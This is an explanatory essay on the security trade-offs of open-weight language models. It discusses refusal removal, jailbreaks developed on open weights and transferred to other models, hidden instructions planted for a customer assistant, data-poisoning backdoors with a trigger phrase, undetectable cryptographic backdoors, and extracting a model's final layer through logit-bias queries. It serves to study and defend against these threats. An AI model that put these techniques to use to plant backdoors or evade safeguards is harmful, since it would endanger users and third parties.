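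That method was designed to remove refusals, but a model can also lose them by accident when a company retrains it for a specialised job. The 2026 paper on restoring safety proposes repairing such a model by copying the part of the original weights responsible for refusals back into it. An honest company might welcome this repair, but someone who removed the refusals on purpose will not use it.

Attackers may not have to retrain anything. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", users' term for a model edited to remove its refusals. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. The 8,000 figure counts listings rather than distinct models, and the edited models may not all work well. Still, once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result,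 anyone can download it.

Retraining can also add some dangerous skills, but Zingg and colleagues note that a model's original training limits how far anyone can improve it this way. A developer can lower that limit by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot says it left out hacking material when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

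### Using an open model to attack another

Attackers, like examiners, can use the weights to search for inputs that get past a model's refusals. Zingg and colleagues report that these white-box attacks can outperform the best black-box ones. White-box attacks have limited value against an attacker's own copy, which the attacker can retrain instead, but they are more useful against a model that someone else is running.

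The easiest target is another copy of the same model. Suppose a shop builds its customer assistant on a published model. An attacker can download that model, privately test hidden instructions until some work, and then place them where the shop's assistant will read them. The attack could still fail if the shop has added filters or retrained its copy, but the attacker has done most of the testing without alerting anyone. Zingg and colleagues give this higher risk of attack as a reason for users with little technical expertise to prefer a closed model, even if the open model would run on a platform with extra safeguards.

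Attacks can also transfer to different models, including closed ones. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which white-box attacks sometimes transferred even to unrelated models. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the developers of closed models have since replaced the models and changed the safeguards. The studies are good evidence that attacks can transfer, but they do not show how often this would work on the closed models of 2026. An attack that works on a closed model also has to get past the host's filters, which the attacker could not practise against.

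A developer cannot avoid this risk by withholding its own weights, since attackers can practise on weights that others have published. For the same reason, one more open release probably adds little risk to closed models when many similar open models are already available. It would add more if the new model were unusually similar to a closed one.

### Altered copies

An attacker can change a model's weights and offer the result under the original name. Some tools can alter individual facts in a model within minutes. Honest users can correct outdated knowledge with them, but an attacker can use the same kind of tool to produce a model that behaves normally except on a chosen subject. This attack targets the people who download the model, whereas people who remove a model's refusals usually want to harm someone else.

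Users can detect the swap by comparing the file's hash with the developer's, but Zingg and colleagues expect that some will not know about this check or will not bother with it. The hash also has to come from the real developer, because a convincing fake website can display a hash that matches its own file.

The hash check does not help people who want an altered copy, such as a compressed version that fits on a laptop or one that a volunteer has retrained for a smaller language. The hash of an altered file never matches the original's, so a mismatch cannot show whether the changes are malicious. These users have to trust whoever made the changes. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified several times by people in different countries. One of those people could add a backdoor, and it may be hard to find out afterwards who did it.

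Software that scans for poisoned models, either by testing their answers or by examining their weights, offers partial protection. Zingg and colleagues describe both methods as effective, but scanners often fail when the poisoning does not depend on a trigger, such as a hidden password. A model that is always slightly biased towards one company's products, for example, has no trigger for a scanner to find.

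### A smaller gain than one might expect

One concern about publishing weights is that it could put the people in the training data at risk. A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in that data. The answer can be sensitive even if the model never repeats the record. For example, if everyone in the training data had the same illness, knowing that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis.

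The three studies that Zingg and colleagues review found that this attack was only marginally stronger with access to the weights. This is probably because the best clue is how confidently the model predicts the record, which an attacker can learn from the model's outputs if the host shows enough of them. The studies appeared between 2019 and 2023, so they do not cover recent models.

The attack is also generally weak against large models that have had only their broad initial training, whether or not their weights are public. It works better on fine-tuned models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' records therefore has more reason to worry about publishing it than the original developer had. If the hospital later discovers that the model reveals private details, it can publish a filter, but it cannot make people who have copies of the model use the filter.

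These findings concern only whether a record was in the training data. They are consistent with the evidence that some models can reproduce most of a book, because a model can store a few famous texts almost word for word while retaining too little of an ordinary record for anyone to tell that the record was in the data.

### Why finding a flaw helps less than in software

People who favour publishing software often argue that more readers find more mistakes, which developers can then correct. The argument depends on correcting the mistakes as well as finding them. Most security fixes in ordinary software change only a few lines of code, and app stores and automatic updaters deliver them to users. A program can also display warnings or refuse to run until its owner installs the fix.

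Zingg and colleagues argue that language models lack a comparable repair. Nobody can confidently identify and correct the few weights responsible for a flaw. Developers can fine-tune the model on better answers or try "unlearning", which is training intended to remove something the model has learned. Neither reliably removes the fault, and sometimes the fault only becomes harder to detect. Only retraining the model from scratch is certain to remove it, and that costs too much to do after every discovery. Even a retrained model may give other unsafe answers, because it can produce text that was not in its training data.

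Updates are also hard to deliver, because no established system sends them to downloaded models, and someone who runs a model offline may never learn that a new version exists. An update may be incompatible with a fine-tuned copy or break what the user built. Tse and colleagues add that a large share of other products may be built on a few open models, so a single flaw can cause many of them to fail together.

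Who a flaw harms matters just as much. A company that ignores a fix for its web server leaves itself and its customers exposed, so it has a reason to install the fix. But if a flaw in a model lets people obtain instructions for a biological weapon, the likely victims have never used the model, and the person seeking the instructions has reason to keep the faulty version. Honest users who install the fix do not make an attack less likely, because they were not going to build a weapon.

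Some flaws harm the system's owner, who therefore wants the fix. For example, hidden text on a web page might make a shopping assistant spend its owner's money. In such cases, each installation of the fix protects someone, as it does with conventional software, although the developer still has to produce a fix that works.

### One flaw in two places

In 2026 Mindgard found a way to turn off refusals in Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 without retraining it. The work took a week. Mindgard says the model then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the flaw to Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published the story.

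If a similar flaw turns up in a model offered only as a hosted service, a developer that takes the report seriously can search its records on the first day for customers who have used the trick and suspend their accounts. It can also add a filter that recognises the trick. If a recent update caused the problem, the developer can return to the previous version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Every customer gets the change at once, and those who would prefer the faulty model cannot keep it.

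The weakness may still be in the weights, and somebody may find a new wording that passes the filter. The developer can then respond again, and each attempt gives it more information about what attackers are doing.

Suppose the same flaw is in a model that people have downloaded. The developer has no record of who has exploited it. It trains the model further, tests it and publishes a corrected version. A company that runs the original unchanged installs the new version within a week. A second company has retrained the original on its own documents and would have to repeat that work and test its product again, so it delays the update. Someone who wants the weapon instructions keeps the original file and learns from the public announcement that the flaw exists.

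Removing the official download would not recover copies people had already made. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model. After its release, people discovered that it could generate images of child sexual abuse. The model was eventually withdrawn, but it still circulates widely. The number of copies can be large. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

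For the third person, however, the flaw was mostly a convenience, because they could have retrained the model or downloaded a copy without refusals. This limits both the harm from announcing a jailbreak for an open model and the benefit of correcting it. Zingg and colleagues similarly argue that strengthening an open model against attack may not improve security, since an adversary can also remove the added protection.

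### The case for open research

Defenders of open weights reply that researchers learned much of what they know about attacks on language models, and about defences against them, by experimenting on open-weight models, and then applied the results to closed ones. Zingg and colleagues partly accept this argument. For example, the work on editing out refusals gave attackers a method that takes few resources, but it also gave researchers a way to study how refusals work and a starting point for the repair described above.

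Closed models are also vulnerable. Zingg and colleagues cite several black-box attacks that already succeed at high rates, so an attacker often doesn't need the weights. A fair comparison of open and closed models therefore has to treat both as breakable. They differ in how much effort an attack takes and in what happens afterwards.

Zingg and colleagues still conclude that attackers gain more from openness than defenders do for jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Their two main reasons are that fixing a model is expensive and that an attacker can keep using the old one. They add that finding a weakness depends largely on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and an attacker who expects to profit may use more than a volunteer researcher. They argue from the available studies and do not measure how many attacks openness prevents or makes possible, so it remains unclear how much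 real harm follows.

Research on open weights may improve the security of closed models more than that of the open models studied. When researchers find a new attack on an open model, a company that hosts a closed model can use the finding to protect all its customers the same day. The open model's publisher can release a fix, but the fix protects only the users who choose to install it.

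## What publishing training data and code adds, and what it cannot prove

Examiners can learn what a model does from its weights, but to learn how it came to do it, they usually need the training data and code as well. Publishing both lets outsiders look up facts that they could otherwise only guess at from the model's behaviour. For almost every model in use today, however, publication falls well short of proving how the developer made the model, although many people treat it as proof, as they would with open-source software.

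### What outsiders can look up

The simplest use of open training data is a text search. If a model scores well on a public test, anyone can search the data for the test questions. A match does not prove that the model's answers depended on the matching text, but it is more direct evidence than a suspiciously high score. A search for exact wording will also miss paraphrased questions. Authors can search for their books, and private individuals can search for their addresses. The search can show an author whether the developer used the book, but not how much of it the model memorized.

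Finding no phone numbers or diagnoses in the training data, or deleting them all, does not guarantee that the model will reveal nothing private. Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which models inferred sensitive facts about people from text that most readers would consider harmless.

Published training code can be reviewed like any other software. Readers can check how the data was filtered and ordered. They can also spot code that would attack their own computers, such as the malicious loading scripts that have come with some models on Hugging Face. When a dataset or component turns out to be faulty, an open pipeline makes it easier to find out who is responsible. Regulators can check whether the developer took reasonable care, for example in removing hazardous material from the data.

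The published data may differ from the data used to train the model. If the developer published only a list of web addresses, an auditor may read a page that has changed since training. An attacker who controls a page can also add poisoned text for the next developer who downloads the pages on the list. Published data can also become unavailable, as the book section of RedPajama, an open dataset, did after reports of copyright infringement.

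Open datasets also contain text generated by other models. NVIDIA's Nemotron learned mathematics and coding largely from such text. A model can inherit traits from the model that generated its training examples, and outsiders often know much less about that earlier model.

### The comparison with software

Even for software, the evidence that more readers find more mistakes is mixed. Zingg and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found no significant difference in the number or severity of vulnerabilities between open-source and closed-source programs. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used open-source encryption library, went unnoticed for years.

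Open-source software can also let users check that a program was built from its published code, an advantage that does not depend on how many people read the code. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. A dishonest vendor could publish clean source code and distribute a program made from something else. Reproducible builds let users detect this. A user compiles the published code under controlled conditions and compares the result, bit by bit, with the program the vendor distributes. If the two match, the program came from that code. The check takes little effort, so a vendor who cheats is likely to be caught.

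The equivalent for a language model would be to run the published training code on the published data and compare the resulting weights with the released ones. An outsider who tried this would almost certainly get different weights, even if the developer had been honest.

### Why training does not repeat exactly

The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

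A graphics chip splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware, which can change the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Gensyn, lists several other reasons why results differ. When calculating a × b + c, some chips round once and others twice. Some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. Different chips also draw different random numbers from the same seed, the starting value that is supposed to fix the sequence. Most machine learning software has a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same set-up. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), identical hardware can also give different results if it schedules the work differently.

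Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit affects every later step. By the end, the two sets of weights no longer match. An auditor cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the developer cheated.

Most outsiders could not afford to repeat the training anyway. Gensyn's OPEN-1B is a small model, with 1.61 billion weights, yet training it took almost 28 days on 48 H100 chips. Part of that time was spent making the run repeatable, but leading models are many times larger.

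A developer can publish a clean dataset and secretly train on additional documents that give the model a political slant or a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer could mislead government auditors in the same way. The auditors might carefully inspect data and code that the developer never used, and their approval would then give the public unjustified confidence.

Publication might still discourage dishonesty by leaving a detailed record for others to examine. Zingg and colleagues doubt that this deters much when detection is unlikely. Their doubt is most convincing for a small hidden addition. A crude lie would be riskier, because outsiders can retrain part of the way from a published checkpoint and check whether the result is roughly similar.

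### A few hundred documents among millions

Even if the published data did produce the weights, it may contain poisoned examples planted by someone other than the publisher. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made the attack harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents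 were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

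A backdoor that produces gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But an attacker would need to get such examples into the fine-tuning data, perhaps through a contractor, and researchers know less about how practical that is.

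In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. This experiment took less compute because the research group EleutherAI had published its Pythia models with their code and intermediate checkpoints, which let the researchers restart training partway through. None of the models tested had more than 13 billion weights, so it remains uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor the largest models.

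Nobody could find 250 bad documents by reading everything. OPEN-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and reading one per second without stopping would take a person more than ten years. Software is faster, but someone has to specify what it looks for. It might catch strings of random tokens, but Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the harmful text never appears word for word in the data, and others that encrypt a hidden ability until the trigger appears. If someone finds a backdoor, the developer can plausibly blame a stranger who posted the text online.

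Some backdoors may be impossible to detect by any practical method. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain cases under standard cryptographic assumptions. The paper's first method works on any model and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, in which case it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to discover the backdoor.

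Someone examining the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, but the second method is undetectable even to someone who also has the architecture and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers particular classifiers that learn from randomly generated features, so it does not establish that anyone can do the same to a large language model. But it shows that open data and code may not be enough to rule out tampering when the developer controls the randomness.

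Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could give up some of that control by publishing a hash of the dataset before training and using a public source of random numbers to choose and order the documents. Outsiders would still need proof that the developer followed the resulting order. Zingg and colleagues also cite a theoretical result from 2025 that lets users remove some backdoors, without finding them, by running the model inside a protective procedure.

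### Four ways to prove how a model was trained

Four methods could link published weights to published data without every user having to retrain the model. They can expose a developer who lies about the training, but they cannot show that the data is safe. If the published dataset contains a poisoned web page, even a perfect proof will only confirm that the model trained on it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, explicitly excludes this kind of poisoning from what its checks can catch.

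In proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training and logs which data and settings led from each one to the next. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a check in which the verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random, because the developer might have trained them on secret data beforehand. The verifier then reruns some of the recorded steps and rejects the log if the results are too far from the recorded checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced the method partly to help owners of stolen models prove that they had trained them, recommends checking only a selection of steps to save computing.

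Because of rounding differences, the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. This could let someone construct a false log in which every step passes. As *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains, proof-of-learning assumes that constructing such a log is at least as hard as training the model. If the assumption is wrong, someone could produce one log showing that a model was trained on a certain document and another showing that it was not. Researchers reported systemic weaknesses in the method in 2023. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making it robust, and efficient enough for large models, as unsolved problems.

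*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two safeguards. The developer commits to a random seed before training. A model also temporarily fits a document too closely after training on it, and the verifier uses this to help check whether the document was really in the data. The paper's checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. Donaghy and colleagues object that such statistical methods could still miss a backdoor, because planting one may take very few documents.

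Zero-knowledge proofs of training replace an approximate match with mathematical certainty. The developer publishes short codes that commit it to specific data and weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that running the agreed training algorithm on that data gives those weights. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the data or repeating the training, so the method could also work for closed models.

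Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkDL* (2023) reports taking less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The systems and networks differ, so these times are hard to compare. At 15 minutes per step, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's 80,957 would take more than two years, even for a network much smaller than a modern language model.

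Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving a different claim. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses test texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves what score the model gets on those texts. For the main operations in a model with 13 billion weights, their prototype took 131 seconds to produce a proof and less than half a second to check one. But the proof covers only the finished model, so it cannot reveal that the developer trained on secret data.

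Verifiable training makes a rerun match the original run exactly. *Hawkeye* describes one approach, which rounds intermediate results so that small hardware differences do not accumulate. Gensyn instead fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random draws and the order of the documents. It released OPEN-1B with its data, training code, hashes for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone with a suitable home computer can replay a step and compare the result bit by bit, even on a different kind of chip.

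OPEN-1B is therefore an exception to the rule that outsiders cannot confirm where a model's weights came from. By Gensyn's own measurements, however, making the training repeatable also made it about five times slower than an optimised standard set-up. The company trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B averaged 50.1 on ten standard tests against OLMo's 61.5. Gensyn also describes the library that makes the calculations repeatable as proprietary, which could leave auditors relying on a tool they cannot fully inspect.

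Repeating the whole run on a single machine with eight H100 chips would take nearly four months at the speed Gensyn measured. The company hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps. Until they have covered the entire run, the chance of catching a cheat depends on how many steps it altered. If the run has N steps, the cheat altered k of them and auditors check s at random, the chance that they select at least one altered step is:

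P = 1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)]

Xia and colleagues calculate that ten checks on a 200-step run have a 5% chance of detecting a cheat who altered one step and a 41% chance of detecting one who altered ten.

Suppose Gensyn had slipped 250 undisclosed documents into 250 different steps of OPEN-1B's training. By the same formula, 100 random checks would have about a 27% chance of selecting one of those steps, and a 95% chance would take nearly 1,000 checks. That is about 1% of the run, so a group of volunteers might manage it. A cheating developer could make the documents harder to find by packing them into fewer steps, but Souly and colleagues found that the attack then needs more poisoned documents.

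A check can take more work than it first appears, because the auditor has to start from an earlier checkpoint and replay every step up to the chosen one. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce this work by concentrating on steps with unusual log entries. In tests that fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. When the tampering consisted of skipping steps without leaving unusual entries, the strategy took 38% longer than random checking. Xia and colleagues also set the number of checks using known attacks, which a real auditor could not do.

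Attested training uses secure hardware so that users can check a model's origins without rerunning the training. The developer trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter. The hardware calculates a hash of the training code and signs it with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The code then records hashes of the data it uses and the weights it produces. Users compare this signed report with the published files, and any change to the code or data shows up as a mismatch.

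With this approach, users have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and they have to trust that nobody has broken the chip's protection. In 2018, researchers extracted the keys from Intel's SGX, one such system. A chip maker may have less reason than a developer to lie about a particular model, but that might not reassure a government trying to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

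Attested training makes a fully transparent release more valuable, because the public needs the data, code and weights to make the full comparison. Zingg and colleagues report that attested training has worked only for fine-tuning and small models, mainly because of hardware limits. NVIDIA has since extended this kind of protection to graphics chips, which may make larger runs possible.

### What disclosure costs

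Poisoners can learn from published code which filter their text has to get past, and Zingg and colleagues cite studies that suggest this helps them evade it. Reviewers may find a gap in the filter first, but fixing it doesn't help a model already trained on the poisoned text.

Open data can also show where a model's safety training is weak. Models are often easier to jailbreak in languages that are less common in their training data, probably because a model can know a language well enough to answer a request but not well enough to recognise it as harmful. An attacker can count how often each language appears in the general data and in the safety examples, then choose one that is much more common in the general data. The developer can use the same counts to decide where to add safety examples, which studies have found to help. Publishing the data probably adds only modest risk, since an attacker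 could try several languages without it.

Lawsuits are a more immediate worry for developers. In July 2026 a federal court in California gave final approval to the settlement of a copyright class action against Anthropic, and The New York Times's case against Microsoft is still pending. Neither company publishes the training data of its main models, so secrecy does not prevent lawsuits. But open data gives claimants proof that the developer used their work, which they might otherwise struggle to get. Zingg and colleagues say that this legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. Customers could also lose access to a model they depend on because of a court case.

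Developers can only partly reduce the risk. Removing duplicate documents makes a model less likely to memorise a passage, and software can delete personal details, although it misses some. The goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of what the model learns to predict, so the model repeats fewer passages word for word. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one document can influence the model, but it is expensive and makes the answers noticeably worse. Outsiders usually cannot confirm that a developer applied any of these measures to the model it released.

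Publishing all the training data can make a model worse, because the developer may have to leave out private, high-quality data whose owners are unlikely to allow its release. Some developers therefore train on private data and publish only the rest, so a search of the published portion cannot prove that a book or a test question was absent from training.

### Models that are open in name

Many models called open source come with only their weights. Earlier studies that Zingg and colleagues review found that even some developers who claimed full transparency kept poor records of where their data came from, which makes it harder to trace responsibility for a faulty dataset.

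The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to call their models open source, because it reduces some obligations for models released under an open-source licence. The lighter rules are meant to encourage openness, but they may also reduce official scrutiny of these models. Someone who chooses an "open" model to search its training data should first check that the developer has published any.

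## What a closed model reveals through its outputs

Keeping a model's weights on a private server stops customers from downloading them, but customers still receive outputs that depend on those weights. In 2024, two teams worked out internal details of commercial language models by sending ordinary paid requests. Developers can make this harder by returning less information, but outside examiners use much of the same information to check the developers' claims.

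### Recovering one layer from the scores

A language model passes each prompt through many layers of calculation. Just before the last layer, the result is a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, and h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, a table of weights with one row for every token in the vocabulary and h columns. The product is the logits, one score per token:

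logits = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each set of 32,000 scores is therefore a mixture of the same 4,096 columns. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this fact into an attack, which a toy model with five tokens and a width of two is enough to show:

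| Token | Row of W (secret) | Scores for prompt 1 | Scores for prompt 2 | Scores for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| D | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| E | −1, 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The hidden vectors behind the three prompts are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (7, 4), but the attacker sees only the scores. The scores for prompt 2 are not a multiple of those for prompt 1, so the width must be at least two. Using only tokens A and B, the attacker works out that the scores for prompt 3 equal twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2. The same formula gives the correct scores for C, D and E, which it would almost certainly fail to do in a wider model. The scores for any further prompt can also be built from those for prompts 1 and 2, with different multipliers each time, because all the scores are combinations of the same two columns.

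The first two columns of scores also give the attacker W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. Using those columns in place of W, with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) as the hidden vectors, gives the same 15 scores, so the attacker can't identify the real W from any number of outputs.

Because real scores contain rounding errors, a new set never fits the earlier ones perfectly. Carlini and colleagues collected slightly more than h sets and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to rank the independent directions in the data by size. The sizes drop sharply after the last real direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, it came at 757 although the official width is 768, and the researchers found that this model does use only 757 dimensions.

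### What it cost on real services

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned every logit. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their logits.

Logit bias and top-five log-probabilities were together enough to recover the gaps between a model's logits. The attacker adds a bias large enough to lift four unlikely tokens into the top five, alongside the token that is normally most likely. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a correction that is the same for every token in that response. Subtracting the most likely token's log-probability from another token's removes the correction, and subtracting the bias then leaves the gap between their original logits. Repeating this four tokens at a time takes 25,000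 requests per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000. Finding only the model's width, h, takes fewer, because the attacker needs scores for only somewhat more than h tokens.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
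| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the weakness independently, published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They measured a width of at most about 4,600 for a slightly newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the measurement.

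These attacks recover very little of a model. In LLaMA 7B, W holds about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, whose calculations are not simple multiplications, and knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. Unlike a thief who copies the weight file, someone who has only W cannot run the model. The width does give some indication of the model's overall size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, according to Finlayson and colleagues, but a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have many more.

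### What providers closed, and what examiners use

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The attack costs about ten times less when someone can set a bias and read log-probabilities in the same request, so forbidding the combination makes the attack more expensive but does not stop it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can still raise another token's bias until the model outputs that token instead, and the bias needed gives the gap between the two logits.

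Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the slowness of this method for protection, and they doubted the protection would last. Once somebody has collected enough outputs to describe everything the last layer can produce, they can calculate most of each new set of scores. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, the slow method takes about 800,000 requests per prompt. By their formula, the shortcut reduces that to roughly 33,000. Whoever builds the description can also share it with others.

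Removing the bias option would block every method known in 2024, but customers use it to ban unwanted words or force answers into a fixed format. A host could instead add random noise to the scores, which would make them less accurate for everybody. It could also pad W with meaningless extra columns so that the model looks wider than it is, but this would mislead auditors as well as competitors.

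Auditors can use W as a model's signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested an output from one checkpoint of Pythia 70M, a small open model, against several checkpoints. Only the checkpoint that produced the output could have generated it; the ones saved just before and after could not. A customer who has recorded a service's signature can therefore detect unannounced changes. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the signature stays the same, the host has probably edited its hidden system prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature also changes, the retraining changed the last layer.

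The same test could catch a company that sells someone else's open-weight model under its own name in breach of the licence. It works without knowing the company's hidden prompt, but a company that expects the test can evade it by retraining the model slightly. If the host is honest, the test is more precise than comparing answers, which is the only other check that customers of a closed model can make.

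In an earlier change, in 2023, OpenAI stopped letting customers combine two interface options to get the log-probability of every token in a text they supplied. Cooper and colleagues needed these log-probabilities to measure how much of a book a model has memorised, so an author who wanted to repeat their test on an OpenAI model would have found it much easier before the change.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that providers should leave the scores available. For this leak they have the better case, since one layer is of little use to a competitor and the signature gives customers a check they otherwise lack. A developer may still worry that somebody will find a way to extract more, and the weights are not the only information at risk. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers trained probes on a model's highest scores to predict attributes that the query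 had not asked about. Even with the top 20 scores and as few as 100 examples, the predictions were better than chance. Beating chance is a low bar, but the result suggests that the few scores an ordinary interface shows can carry information that a host expected to stay hidden.

### Explaining decisions to the people affected

Many models that help decide medical diagnoses, jobs or criminal sentences are far smaller than a chatbot. The people affected have good reason to ask why a decision went against them. The company can answer with an explanation calculated from the model, but this gives an attacker another output to study.

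A common kind of explanation is the gradient, which gives one number for the effect of each input. Suppose a lender scores applicants as three times their income minus twice their debt. The gradient is 3 for income and −2 for debt for every applicant, and those two numbers fully specify the model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that one such explanation is enough to copy any linear model.

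An attacker who can see gradients can also provably recover a small neural network with one hidden layer of h units. Each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. When one unit switches, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's contribution. The attacker uses binary search along a straight line through the possible inputs to find each jump, and so recovers the units one at a time. More queries determine whether each contribution is positive or negative. The number of queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of how many input features the model has. Without gradients, the attacker would have to multiply that by the number of features.

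Milli and colleagues trained copies of image-recognition networks to match the originals' predictions and gradients. With a small network for handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 when it learned from predictions alone. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two larger networks. The copies matched the originals in accuracy but were not necessarily identical to them. The method does not carry over easily to language models, because their inputs are whole tokens.

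Explanations can also reveal whose records were in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations make membership inference easier, where an attacker who already has someone's record tries to tell whether the model was trained on it. Training tends to push the boundary between two decisions away from the training records, so a small change to one of them hardly affects the result and the numbers in its explanation are all small. New records are more often near the boundary, where some of the numbers are large. The attacker sets a threshold for how much the numbers vary and guesses that any record below it was in the training data.

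The attack worked on models trained on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays. It did no better than guessing on census data and the records of diabetic patients, and it also failed on two sets of photographs. Much of this difference probably comes from how closely each model fits its training data. The Texas model was right about 98% of the records it had trained on but only 52% of new ones, whereas the census model scored 85% on both. The service's explanation added nothing when the attacker could also see how wrong the model's prediction was for each record, so explanations reveal most when a service shows little else.

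SmoothGrad blurs a model's explanations by averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing when they used these averages to infer whether someone's data was in the training set, but Milli and colleagues found them practically as good as exact gradients for copying the model. A lender that adopted SmoothGrad would therefore protect its past customers but still expose its scoring method. Its applicants might also get worse explanations, because the altered copies can be unlike any real application and the model may behave oddly on them.

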